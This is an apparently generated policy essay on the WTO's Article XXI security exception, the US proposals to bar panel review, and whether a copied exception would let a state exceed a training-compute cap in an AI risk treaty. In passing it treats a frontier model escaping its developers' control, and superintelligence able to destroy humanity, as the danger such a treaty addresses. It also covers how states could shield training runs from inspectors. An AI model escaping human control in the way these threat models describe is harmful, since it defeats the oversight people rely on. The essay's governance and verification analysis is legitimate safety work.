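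Because the United States has kept the Appellate Body without a quorum since 2019, an appeal now blocks a panel's report indefinitely. As Howse (2026) explains in *The World Trade Organization After Trump*, a panel report binds the losing state only if there is no appeal, and the winner may retaliate only if the loser fails to comply with a binding report. The loser can therefore avoid both the ruling and retaliation by filing a notice of appeal.

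The United States gave notice of its appeal on 26 January 2023, according to the journalist Kanth in *WTO* (2024). The next day, Ambassador María Pagán told the other members that Washington "will not cede decision-making" about its security to panels. She also warned them not to take the appeal as a request to "reevaluate our national security decisions" (USTR, *Statements by the United States*, 2023). The United States denied that any WTO body could decide the matter, so the appeal served only to stop the panel reports. Washington also announced that it would not comply with them, according to *Straight to Rebalancing*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

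Pagán complained that China and Türkiye had already retaliated illegally against American exports. The complaint is fair under the ordinary dispute rules, which require a state to wait for a binding ruling and then give the loser a reasonable time to comply before retaliating. But the American appeal ensured that no binding ruling would come, so a complainant that followed those rules would have waited indefinitely.

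The United States still opposes new appointments to the Appellate Body. In November 2024 it blocked Colombia's proposal, made on behalf of 130 members, to fill the seven vacancies. In September 2026 it blocked the selection process for the hundredth time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. The security exception has made a settlement harder. Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* reports that, before the 2024 ministerial conference, the United States made the question of whether panels may review Article XXI(b) a key sticking point in the talks on restoring dispute settlement.

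### What the United States has proposed

Pagán also announced in January 2023 that the United States would seek an authoritative interpretation of Article XXI, which the members adopt and panels must then follow. The United States submitted a formal two-part proposal on 11 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration.

The first was a draft interpretation under which each member would determine for itself whether its action was necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances existed. A panel "shall not review" a state's use of the exception and could only note in its report that the state had invoked it. This is the broadest reading of "which it considers", and the panel in Russia's case had rejected it.

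In return, the second part would let harmed states bring a non-violation complaint, which seeks redress for lost trade benefits without alleging a breach. Under the guidelines reproduced in IELP Blog's *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* (2024), the complainant would agree not to challenge the security claim. The defendant would agree not to contest the complaint, provided the complainant had not already retaliated. Arbitrators would then decide only how much trade the complainant had lost because of the measure, and the complainant could withdraw tariff concessions of the same value. China and Türkiye had already retaliated, so they would not have met the condition for an uncontested complaint.

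The blog had long favoured immediate redress of this kind, but asked whether a government that invoked security so often was ready for all the arbitrations that might follow. It also expressed doubt that the incoming Trump administration would support the proposal.

The Trump administration took up only the first part. In *On WTO Reform* (15 December 2025), it asked for a "shared understanding" that would prevent "second-guessing" of security decisions, but it offered no draft text and mentioned no remedy.

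A footnote in the same paper, which USTR (2025) also published, answers a charge of inconsistency. The United States objects to letting WTO members declare themselves developing countries and claim special treatment, yet it wants every member to judge its own security. It answers that development can be measured, whereas only the state itself can say what its security interests are, whether they are essential and what it considers necessary to protect them. This answer is reasonable on those points, but it leaves out the circumstances the article lists. Outsiders can observe a war or a break in diplomatic relations at least as easily as a country's level of development, and the United States lost its five cases on that part of the article.

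The third paper, WTO document WT/GC/W/998, is dated 20 March 2026. USTR (2026) released it three days later, just before the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. In it, the United States returned to the substance of the 2024 interpretation. Each member would decide for itself whether a measure is necessary and whether the circumstances that justify it exist, and a panel's report would note only that the member had invoked the exception. The paper contains no guidelines on compensation, and its section on security does not mention non-violation complaints.

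| Paper | Who decides whether a listed circumstance exists | What a panel could do | Remedy offered to the harmed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | The invoking state | Note the invocation | Arbitration on the amount of harm, then equivalent retaliation |
| December 2025 | Not specified, but no "second-guessing" | Not specified | None |
| March 2026 | The invoking state | Note the invocation | None |

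IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* asked whether the 2024 guidelines were still under consideration. The GATT still allows non-violation complaints, whatever the United States now thinks of them, so a harmed state could try to bring one. But the proposed interpretation would apply in "any dispute" in which a member invokes the exception. A defendant could argue that this wording also stops a panel from deciding a non-violation complaint, and if the panel agreed, the harmed state would get nothing.

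### Rebalancing in figures

Rebalancing means that the harmed state withdraws trade benefits worth as much as those it lost, while the original measure stays in place. Suppose country B sells country A $1 billion of steel a year. A has promised to keep its duty on steel at or below 5%, but raises it to 25% and cites national security. B's sales fall to $600 million, a loss of $400 million a year.

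If arbitrators accept that figure, B may raise its own duties until A loses about the same amount. B buys $800 million of farm machinery a year from A, and might set a duty that it expects to halve this trade. A's exporters then lose $400 million a year as well. A keeps its steel duty, and nobody has ruled on whether its security claim was sound.

The procedures differ mainly in how long B has to wait. Howse notes that an ordinary WTO dispute can easily take three years if the parties use every step, and that the WTO gives no relief for past harm. B would lose $1.2 billion before it could lawfully respond. If an arbitration under the 2024 guidelines took one year, B would lose $400 million. If A appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, B would keep losing $400 million a year with no lawful response under the dispute rules.

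Rebalancing does not compensate B's steelmakers, and it makes B's farmers pay more for machinery. It mainly gives A a reason to reconsider, and only if B buys enough from A. Howse points out that small countries often cannot retaliate without harming themselves, because they need the imports they would restrict. His example is Antigua, which won a case against the United States over internet gambling and then struggled to enforce it. Rebalancing also requires estimating the harm in money, which is much easier for lost steel sales than for the risk from a dangerous AI model.

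Without the 2024 guidelines, a harmed state would have to rely on the existing rules for non-violation complaints, and no such complaint has yet succeeded at the WTO. CSIS describes three obstacles. First, the complainant must show that it could not reasonably have anticipated the measure when it negotiated the tariff concession. Few people expected the American steel tariffs, but Article XXI and the US law behind the tariffs were already in force, so the United States could argue that other states should have anticipated them.

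The second obstacle is the remedy. For non-violation complaints, the dispute rules provide for a "mutually satisfactory adjustment" and do not mention retaliation. Simon Lester, a founder of the legal information service WorldTradeLaw.net, concludes that retaliation is unavailable. Nicholas Lamp, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, thinks a complainant could still retaliate through the general enforcement procedure.

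Finally, the special procedure applies only if a panel finds that the security measure does not conflict with the agreement. A panel would therefore have to assess the measure's legality, which the United States wants to avoid. Lamp expects a lighter assessment when nobody contests legality, but the panel would still have to make one.

The 2024 guidelines would have avoided most of these difficulties, because the defendant would have agreed in advance not to contest the complaint and to accept retaliation. Omitting the guidelines in 2026 therefore removed most of what made the first proposal a bargain between the two sides.

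### The votes and the reactions

Article IX of the WTO Agreement lets members adopt an interpretation by a three-quarters majority of all members, or 125 of 166. It also forbids them to use an interpretation to undermine the separate rules on amendments. Opponents could argue that the American text would do this, because panels could no longer enforce the limits listed in Article XXI(b).

A vote is unlikely in any case. The trade lawyer Alan Sykes writes in Freedom Frequency's *Lessons for Designing a Better Trading System* that the WTO makes all its important decisions by consensus and never uses its supermajority voting powers for them. Many developing countries want to keep the consensus rule. South Centre's *MC14 Mapping of WTO Reform Submissions* (2026) lists a paper on preserving it from the African Group and the African, Caribbean and Pacific Group, and the African Group strongly reaffirmed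 its support in March 2026. Under consensus, a single objection from China or any other member would defeat the American text.

The proposal made no progress at the Yaoundé conference in March 2026. Policy Interns' *Wishing to Overhaul American Led WTO Reform Post MC14* (2026) lists the exclusion of self-declared security measures from review among the main American aims there, and concludes that the conference achieved relatively little. Much of the bargaining concerned a ban on customs duties for digital transmissions. In May, the American ambassador, Barloon, said that 164 members had supported a compromise and two had not, which was enough to block it (*WTO General Council Meeting*, 2026). Barloon also rejected the draft work programme on reform as "flawed".

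Because of the failure, members' long-standing moratorium on non-violation complaints under the intellectual property agreement lapsed when the conference ended. A country in Qatar's position could now try such a complaint over pirated broadcasts, though it would face the same obstacles as in a case about goods.

Since June 2026, ambassadors have coordinated talks on decision-making, development, fair competition, and basic principles such as non-discrimination. None of these talks is about security, although the United States had asked to discuss it. According to Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, the coordinators' first reports in August showed sharp disagreement even on the subjects on the agenda.

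The General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences, met on 5 and 6 October. Almost 60 delegations spoke about reform, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). The European Union and the United States called for more specific discussions, while several smaller delegations complained that there were too many meetings. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported that the Council decided nothing on reform. In separate talks on dispute settlement, members agreed in September that they first needed to relearn the system's history. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) gives the 2028 ministerial conference as the current target for some kind of outcome.

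Other governments have shown their views on Article XXI more clearly in disputes than in these talks. The European Union shares some of the American agenda, including a debate on whether members must always treat each other equally. But it told the panel in Russia's case that whether an emergency existed was a matter of objective fact. China accepted in that case that states have wide discretion over their own security interests. It then sued over the steel tariffs, won, and put the ruling on the members' agenda in January 2023.

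Developing countries have concentrated on consensus, technical capacity and room for industrial policy. WTO (2026), an account of a reform meeting on 23 October, lists papers from China, the African Group and the least developed countries under basic principles and does not mention Article XXI. Not all of these governments oppose the American view, since India has excluded review of security decisions in one of its treaties. But India agreed to that with a partner it chose, while the United States is asking everyone to accept it.

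### The case for ending review

The United States argues that no state would or should withdraw a measure it considers necessary for its essential security. On this view, a ruling against such a measure is futile, and litigation draws a trade organisation into political disputes it cannot settle. The United States adds that many trade agreements, including some between close allies, already let governments judge for themselves what their essential security requires.

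Howse makes a stronger version of the argument about harm to the institution. He believes that if the Appellate Body had still existed and had upheld the steel rulings, the United States and the WTO would have faced a major crisis, because probably no American administration would have accepted them. He thinks the WTO's commitment to legal rulings made it averse to political escape clauses, which let a government depart from a rule without a court's permission. Under the old GATT, Sweden said it was willing to face a panel over its shoe quotas, but the dispute ended without one.

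Sykes makes a similar case for diplomacy. GATT members completed eight rounds of negotiations between 1947 and 1994, while the WTO has not completed a large one since it opened. Sykes partly blames binding rulings, which became precedents that important members regarded as illegitimate and could not change. He also blames the WTO's obstacles to agreements among smaller groups and the rise of China's state-led economy, so it is hard to tell how much the rulings contributed.

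The old system also relied on restraint by both sides. *Security Exception in WTO Law Entering a New Era* describes a tradition in which members rarely invoked the exception and rarely challenged security measures. The American proposals would require restraint from complainants but not from the governments that invoke the exception. That matters because the recent American measures included tariffs on steel from Norway and Switzerland, whereas most earlier uses of the emergency clause responded to armed conflicts or acute crises.

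Critics also object to the panels' standard on practical grounds. Pagán argued that it lets governments act only "when it is too late". IELP Blog's *Security Exceptions Redux* (2024) adds that a government might cut off economic relations just to prove there is an emergency, then restore them some years later. This is a serious problem, but a better definition of an emergency would address it without ending review.

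### The case for keeping it

If the invoking state decides both whether its measure is necessary and whether an emergency exists, it can escape any GATT obligation by citing Article XXI. CSIS warns that governments increasingly describe economic aims as security, and that they would learn from an exit from the normal rules that "it is better to ask for forgiveness than permission". CSIS was criticizing the idea of replacing review with non-violation complaints, but the criticism applies more strongly to the 2026 text, under which a government would face no agreed consequence for invoking the exception.

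Rulings also settle who may retaliate. In the steel example, A says its duty protects its security, and B says it is only recovering its losses. Without a ruling, B chooses its own figure, perhaps $600 million instead of $400 million, and A can treat the difference as a new injury and respond to it. Under review, a panel decides for both sides who broke the rules, and an arbitrator limits the response. The 2024 proposal would have kept that limit and given up only the panel's decision about the breach.

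A ruling's main aim is to get the measure withdrawn, but if the state refuses, the ruling can still let complainants lawfully retaliate up to a set amount. This is the best reply to the claim that rulings are futile. In two early WTO cases, over its banana import rules and its ban on hormone-treated beef, the European Union lost and then put up with sanctions for years instead of complying. Howse compares this to a company that breaks a contract and pays the damages.

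The futility argument is most convincing for measures that a government really believes it needs for its defence, and harder to accept for a rule on labelling goods from Hong Kong. The American position does not distinguish between the two, and under the March 2026 text no panel could either. On balance the case for some review is stronger, although the United States has a point that a trade panel should not be able to order a country to give up its defences. The 2024 guidelines came closest to meeting both concerns, but let rich countries buy their way out of their promises.

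### Defying a ruling and preventing one

The European Union refused to comply in those two cases but did not challenge the general authority of the panels or the Appellate Body. It accepted that it had lost and that other states could penalize it for not complying. The United States rejected the panels' authority over its security claims and used the appeal to keep the rulings against it from becoming binding. A court keeps some influence over a state that refuses as the European Union did, but almost none over one that refuses as the United States did.

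The WTO was supposed to prevent this by ending the defendant's veto over panels and their reports. But its founders required consensus to appoint Appellate Body members and gave every losing party a right of appeal. Once one member had blocked appointments until the Appellate Body was empty, any losing party could block a ruling by appealing it. Saudi Arabia did so in 2020, in its case under the matching security exception in the intellectual property agreement, more than two years before the United States did.

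In practice, review of the WTO's security exceptions has bound only states that accept it. Both governments that lost such a case appealed to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases, so the rulings against them were not adopted. The only such report that members have adopted is from the case that Russia won as the defendant.

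## Would military frontier AI development pass an Article XXI test?

If the parties to an AI risk agreement accepted review, and the losing party could not block a ruling by appealing it, the outcome of a dispute would depend on how they had worded the security exception. Negotiators short of time might well copy Article XXI, since most of their governments are already bound by it.

### A hypothetical case

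In this hypothetical, an agreement caps training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, at 10²⁴. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same cap. The hypothetical agreement repeats Article XXI word for word, and a tribunal interprets that text as the 2019 WTO panel did.

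State A then trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the cap, in a data centre that its defence ministry runs. It wants the model to find weaknesses in foreign military networks and to fix those in its own. State B, a rival that also builds frontier models, complains. The two countries trade heavily and keep embassies in each other's capitals, though each restricts sales of sensitive technology to the other. State A invokes the security exception, and its officials honestly believe the country needs the model for its defence.

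The exception covers "any action", which is broad enough to include training a model. But State A still has to bring the training under one of the listed circumstances.

### Fissionable materials

Developers train models with chips, electricity and data, and none of these fits subparagraph (i). "Relating to" requires a close and genuine link, and training a general-purpose model is not a means of controlling uranium, even if State A's data centre runs on nuclear power or the model could help to design a warhead. A model built only to look after a nuclear stockpile might qualify, though training it would probably take far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

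Drafters could add AI to the list, and there is a precedent: the WTO's 1994 services agreement extends its version of the nuclear item to fusionable materials. But while the nuclear item exempts only a small part of world trade from the GATT's rules, an AI item in an AI risk agreement would exempt the activity that the agreement is supposed to limit. State A would not have to show that there was an emergency to use it.

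### Does military supply include training a model?

Subparagraph (ii) suits State A better. It requires no emergency either, and a data centre under a defence ministry is easy to describe as part of a "military establishment". But the provision covers only "traffic" in arms and other military supplies, so State A would have to connect its training run to such traffic.

Chips are the easiest candidate because they are physical goods, and a ministry that buys thousands of them for a military data centre is plainly supplying a military establishment. The provision also covers indirect supply, which would help State A if a commercial cloud company had bought the chips first. The drafters added "directly or indirectly" in August 1947, according to a footnote in the WTO panel's report. So if the agreement limited chip purchases, State A could probably justify exceeding the limit. But the cap in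 the hypothetical applies to training, and a justification for buying chips does not obviously extend to using them to train above the cap.

A WTO dispute between China and the United States could have tested how far the provision covers chips. On 12 December 2022, China requested consultations over American controls on advanced chips, supercomputer parts, chipmaking equipment and related services. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the case, DS615, as pending. China relied on the WTO's agreements on goods, services, investment measures and intellectual property. Its commerce ministry said the controls "threatened the stability of the global industrial supply chains", according to Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*.

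Almost four years later, no panel has ruled on the complaint. At the start of the case, Taiwan, which belongs to the WTO as a separate customs territory, asked to join the consultations because of its large chip industry. In its reply, USTR reserved the US position that national security issues are not open to dispute settlement.

If DS615 ever reached a panel that reviewed the security claim, the United States would have trouble proving an emergency under the 2022 rulings, because it still has working relations with China. It would probably do better to argue that the controls concern goods that would supply China's armed forces. The panel would then have to decide how much military use is enough when a chip has both military and civilian buyers, and its answer would matter a great deal to State A.

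State A could also point to the finished model. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and trade lawyers disagree about whether a file sent over a network counts as a good. State A might therefore have a better case if its ministry delivered the weights to the army on a hard drive instead of by cable, though that distinction is a poor basis for a rule about catastrophic risk. In any case, even if State A called the model an "implement of war", the provision covers only traffic in such implements, and a ministry that trains a model for its own forces has not traded anything.

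That leaves the training itself, which is a kind of production. The 1955 American treaty with Iran mentions both the production of arms and traffic in them, whereas Article XXI mentions only traffic. The omission is a good but not conclusive argument against State A, because a trade agreement has less reason to mention what a country makes for itself.

State A could reply that one party can now supply computing to another without shipping any goods. A US rule of November 2026 supports this by requiring a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule brings controls on remote access further into line with those on physical shipments. If a government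 treats rented computing much like a shipment of chips, a tribunal might do so too. But the United States needed a new rule because a Chinese company could get around the controls on shipments by using chips in another country.

Under the GATT's wording, State A should probably lose this argument. But negotiators adapting the clause to AI would notice that "traffic in goods" fits badly, and might replace it with something like "the development or supply of AI systems for a military establishment". That would exempt State A even in peacetime, without an emergency.

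The exception could also exempt much of the commercial AI industry, because militaries use the same models as everyone else. One example is Claude, a general-purpose model made by the American company Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerns the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain, which presupposes that a commercial product can be a military supply. Under a clause that covers indirect supply, any company with a defence contract could claim that its next training run served the military. The claim would often be partly true, so a tribunal could not dismiss it as a pretext.

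### Is an AI race an emergency?

State A would also argue that its rivalry with State B is an "other emergency in international relations". The 2019 definition gives this argument some support because it includes heightened tension that gives rise to defence interests, and a race to build models that can disable an army's networks clearly gives rise to such interests. State A could compare itself to the United States in 1940, which was preparing for a war it had not yet joined.

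A state invoking Article XXI could easily show that governments treat frontier AI as a security matter. According to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November 2026 rule to stop others from exploiting sensitive technology in ways that threaten American security. But a security concern is not the same as an emergency. Morrison Foerster explain that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. American relations with Singapore are not close to collapse. Governments now control AI chips as ordinary policy, so a tribunal that accepted such controls as proof of an emergency would have to find one almost everywhere.

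There are better reasons to think State A would lose. The panels of December 2022 looked for a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations, but State A and State B still trade and exchange ambassadors. They have also joined a treaty on the subject they disagree about. The steel panels found no emergency in excess capacity partly because governments were discussing it in the usual forums, and the AI risk agreement would be such a forum.

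The history of the rivalry also counts against State A. An emergency is supposed to arise unexpectedly, but the race with State B had been going on for years when State A signed the agreement, and was a main reason it signed. The WTO panel cited the 1919 Covenant of the League of Nations, which applied the word "emergency" to any war or threat of war. By that standard, State A would have to show that the race threatened to turn into a war.

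A sudden discovery might change this. If State A learned that State B was weeks away from a model that could disable its nuclear forces, the danger would be unexpected and urgent. State A would then have to persuade the tribunal that the discovery was real, probably without revealing how it found out. But in the hypothetical as given, the rivalry looks like a serious political difference with military consequences, and a tribunal following the 2022 panels would reject the defence.

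### The good-faith test looks for the wrong thing

Now suppose that relations with State B have broken down, so the tribunal accepts that there is an emergency. State A must explain its essential security interests and show that the model could plausibly protect them. This would be much easier for State A than it was for Russia, whose ban on wallpaper was hard to connect with defence. Defending the country's networks is part of protecting its territory and population, a model that finds flaws in software can plausibly help, and State A wants the model for the reason it gives. The tribunal would leave the question of necessity to State A, and State A would win.

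In a trade dispute, this would usually be the right result. Bad faith there means disguising a commercial measure as a security measure, and a test that detects this prevents most of the abuse that the drafters feared in 1947. Some genuine security measures will pass the test and hurt other countries' exporters, but WTO members accepted that when they agreed to the exception.

The danger that an AI risk agreement addresses would exist even if a state's military purpose were sincere. If a model trained with 10²⁶ operations could escape its developers' control, it could do so whether they built it to defend their country or to sell subscriptions. A military purpose may even increase the danger, since a defence ministry may train a model specifically to attack and may allow few outsiders to test it. A military site might protect the weights better against theft, but this would not make the model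 itself safer.

The good-faith test might reduce the risk only slightly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose governments invoke the exception for ten training runs above the cap, eight for sincere military reasons and two for commercial reasons that they describe as military. Suppose also each run has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A perfect good-faith test would stop only the two commercial runs, which would lower the chance to 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%, a reduction of less than a fifth.

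One state's sincere fear can also give another state reason to be afraid. State A trains its model because it fears what State B might build. State B then has good reason to fear State A, trains a larger model and passes the same test. Neither government has lied, but the cap no longer restrains either. Scher and colleagues describe those racing to build superintelligence, if they worry about the risks at all, as stuck in a collective action problem. An agreement helps by stopping each side from doing what it would otherwise sincerely think necessary, and an exception for sincere fear would remove that restraint just when the parties need it.

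The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government may regard a limit on AI as a security threat in itself. Anthropic refused to relax its contract's restrictions on military use of Claude because it was worried about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Secretary Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. They also ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

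Two courts reviewed these events under different laws. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record of its reasons "slim" and ruled that the government had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. In a separate case in September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 to uphold the decision to exclude Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

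These cases concern American law, not a treaty, and the appeal may not be over, since Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Still, the two rulings show that a review of motives can go either way. The California court found an improper motive behind a security claim and ruled against the government. The appeals court accepted as reasonable the Pentagon's fear of a restriction on what an AI model would do, and that was enough for the government to win. A compute cap also restricts AI, and a defence ministry could fear it just as sincerely.

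State B's one good reply under the existing test is to compare State A to the 2019 panel's example of a state that relabels trade interests as security interests. State A had agreed to deal with the danger from State B's models through the cap and inspections. State B could argue that by citing the same danger as a reason to ignore the cap, State A is taking an interest out of the system in much the same way. A bold tribunal might accept this. But State A would answer, correctly, that its interest was always a security interest and that it has relabelled nothing. To rule for State B, the tribunal would have to extend the idea of bad faith to a government that is telling the truth.

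### What State A could hide from inspectors

The analysis so far assumes that the tribunal knows what State A did. In practice, State B might be unable to prove it, because paragraph (a) of Article XXI lets a state withhold information on its own judgment, even without an emergency or any other circumstance listed in paragraph (b).

In the GATT, paragraph (a) mostly lets a government keep its reasons secret. Russia published its transit rules, since traders had to follow them, and relied on paragraph (a) only to avoid explaining why it had adopted them. A training run leaves no such public record. To tell whether State A has exceeded the cap, inspectors need to know how many chips its data centre holds and what those chips have been computing. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to chips. State A could invoke paragraph (a) to avoid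 declaring the site, handing over its computing records or letting anyone in.

State B might argue that paragraph (a) does not cover inspections, because admitting inspectors is not the same as furnishing information. That is a fair reading of the words, but inspectors enter a building to learn things, and State A would say that admitting them discloses what they see. A good-faith check would not help State B much either, because armed forces have honest reasons to hide the size and purpose of their computing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

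A tribunal could hold State A's silence against it, but that would help State B only once it had enough evidence to bring a case. Satellite images and power consumption might reveal a large data centre without showing whether it was training a new model or running old ones. Paragraph (a) is therefore more damaging in an AI risk agreement than in the GATT. A state could use it to conceal the breach as well as the justification, and might never need to invoke paragraph (b).

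### The same case under three texts

The result depends on which version of the clause the agreement contains. The table compares the 2019 reading of Article XXI, the reading the United States proposed in March 2026, and a clause with no list of circumstances, like the one in the US–Colombia trade agreement.

| What State A does | 2019 reading | 2026 US reading | Clause with no list |
|---|---|---|---|
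| Trains a military model while relations with State B are working | Loses, unless training counts as military supply | Wins by invoking the clause | Wins on good faith and plausibility |
| Trains the same model during a war or a breakdown in relations | Wins | Wins by invoking the clause | Wins on good faith and plausibility |
| Trains a commercial model in normal times and calls it military | Loses, unless it can pass the model off as military supply | Wins by invoking the clause | Loses if State B can expose the real purpose |
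| Keeps inspectors out of its data centre | Probably allowed under paragraph (a) | Probably allowed under paragraph (a) | Probably allowed, as a measure State A considers necessary |

Under the US reading, the tribunal would only note that State A had invoked the exception, which would have the same effect on the cap as a ruling in State A's favour. The clause with no list would protect the cap better only if the government was lying. Only the 2019 reading could stop a State A that invoked the exception sincerely, and it could do so only in normal times.

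### Could a strict list be enough?

The best argument for copying Article XXI is that rivals mostly race in peacetime, while they still trade and negotiate. A tribunal that applied the listed circumstances strictly would find that the exception doesn't cover such a race, without having to question anyone's sincerity. The WTO record supports this, since the panels that found no emergency never had to judge whether the government's security policy was wise. If the agreement also kept the exception for military supply as narrow as the GATT's wording suggests, State A would lose its case.

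That is a substantial advantage of a closed list, and it makes the 2019 reading clearly better than the other two. But that reading would protect the cap less reliably than it seems to, partly because powerful states are so often involved in a conflict somewhere. Suppose State A is at peace with State B but is fighting a third country, State C. The war satisfies the emergency clause, and State A trains its model during the war. A model that attacks networks could plausibly help against State C, so State A passes the test, even though the model worries State B far more.

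In April 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a US appeals court, refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk while the case continued. It weighed the company's financial losses against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. State A could make much the same argument to a tribunal, which would ask only whether it was plausible.

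A strict list would also lift the cap on training during a crisis, when the cap would be most useful. When relations between State A and State B collapse, each has the strongest reason to hurry and the least reason to tell the other about an accident. Relaxing trade rules in such a crisis, by contrast, makes sense because governments need control over their borders and supplies.

Finally, the emergency clause requires only that a state act during the emergency. This works fairly well for trade restrictions, which a government can lift when the crisis ends and which other members can challenge if it does not. But if State A trained a model in the last month of a short war, it would still have the weights years later, and nothing in Article XXI would require it to delete them.

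## Should an AI risk agreement exempt military work at all?

Negotiators could leave military work outside the treaty, so that no government would need a security exception like Article XXI to keep its armed forces free of limits on frontier AI. Or they could apply the same limits to everyone, including armed forces. Researchers have proposed both, while governments have mostly avoided the question.

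### Proposals that cover only civilian AI

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries whose regulators enforced common safety standards. Certified countries could refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries and stop selling those countries specialised chips. One model for the plan was the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose 1944 founding treaty applies to civil aircraft but not to aircraft in military, customs or police service.

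This division works fairly well in aviation, because a fighter and an airliner are different machines. Even so, the 1944 treaty requires governments to have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they regulate their state aircraft, including military ones, since both use the same airspace. Frontier AI is harder to divide. In 2023 companies were training the most capable models, mostly for commercial customers, so a civilian agreement would have covered most of the danger. Now that armed forces use commercial models too, a government could take a project out of such an agreement by putting it under its defence ministry.

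The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, both from 2024, also leave out military work. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The convention excludes national defence and lets governments exclude activities that protect their national security.

### A draft treaty without a military exemption

The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, contains no security exception. Each party promises to stay within the 10²⁴ cap on training and not to let anyone in its jurisdiction exceed it. The first promise binds the government itself, so it covers a defence ministry.

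Smaller projects would also need permission. Anyone planning a training run of more than 10²² operations, which 16 high-end chips from 2025 could complete in about a week, would have to report it in advance and get written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The US Army would therefore need a Chinese inspector's approval to train even a fairly small model.

State A's honest account of its defensive military aims would not help it if it exceeded the training limits. The draft's definitions require the parties to assume that unauthorised training above those limits aims at superintelligence, meaning AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

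The draft allows exceptions for particular activities. Its technical body may authorise larger runs for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and anything else its director considers safe, although the United States or China could veto each decision. A narrow military tool might qualify, but the state that wanted it could not make that decision alone.

Instead of exempting armed forces, the agreement could rely more on automated checks at their sensitive sites and give inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues recognise that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but insist that someone must verify that their data centres are not doing prohibited work. They also concede that other countries might think the different treatment unfair.

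The voting rules weaken this equal treatment. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that acts by consensus. The council would have to approve any surprise inspection of a suspected site and, apparently, any finding that a party had broken the agreement. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own military site, much as a defendant could block a panel under the old GATT. Any members the council added would have the same veto.

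Some checks would not depend on that vote. Inspectors would monitor declared data centres continuously, and each party could use its own satellites and spies. A party with credible evidence of a violation could also act alone, beginning with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotaging or bombing the data centre. The draft bases this on the right of self-defence, so a state's security would justify enforcing the limits rather than escaping them. But attacking a nuclear power's data centre to enforce a limit on computing would be very dangerous.

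### What governments have said

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
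- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement contains nothing about military or state-run development. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's main principle, that humans must always keep control of AI systems, has no military exception as written. But it is unclear whether "developers" includes a defence ministry that trains its own models. Such a ministry would also be reluctant to let independent experts examine those models.

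Britain may have its own reasons for leaving this question open. Advancing military AI is a priority for the country, according to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026). Burnham's first speech to the United Nations, in September, combined a call for global AI rules with plans for an AI defence partnership with the United States (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). The compact also depends on other governments. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Chatham House, 2026) argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs the United States and China on board.

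Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the technology's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That phrase is broad enough to cover military AI, but it does not limit what either country may build.

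The American account was more specific about armed forces. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement covers how armed forces use AI, not which models they develop. State A could train its model at a hundred times the cap and still comply, as long as an officer took part in each decision to attack. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

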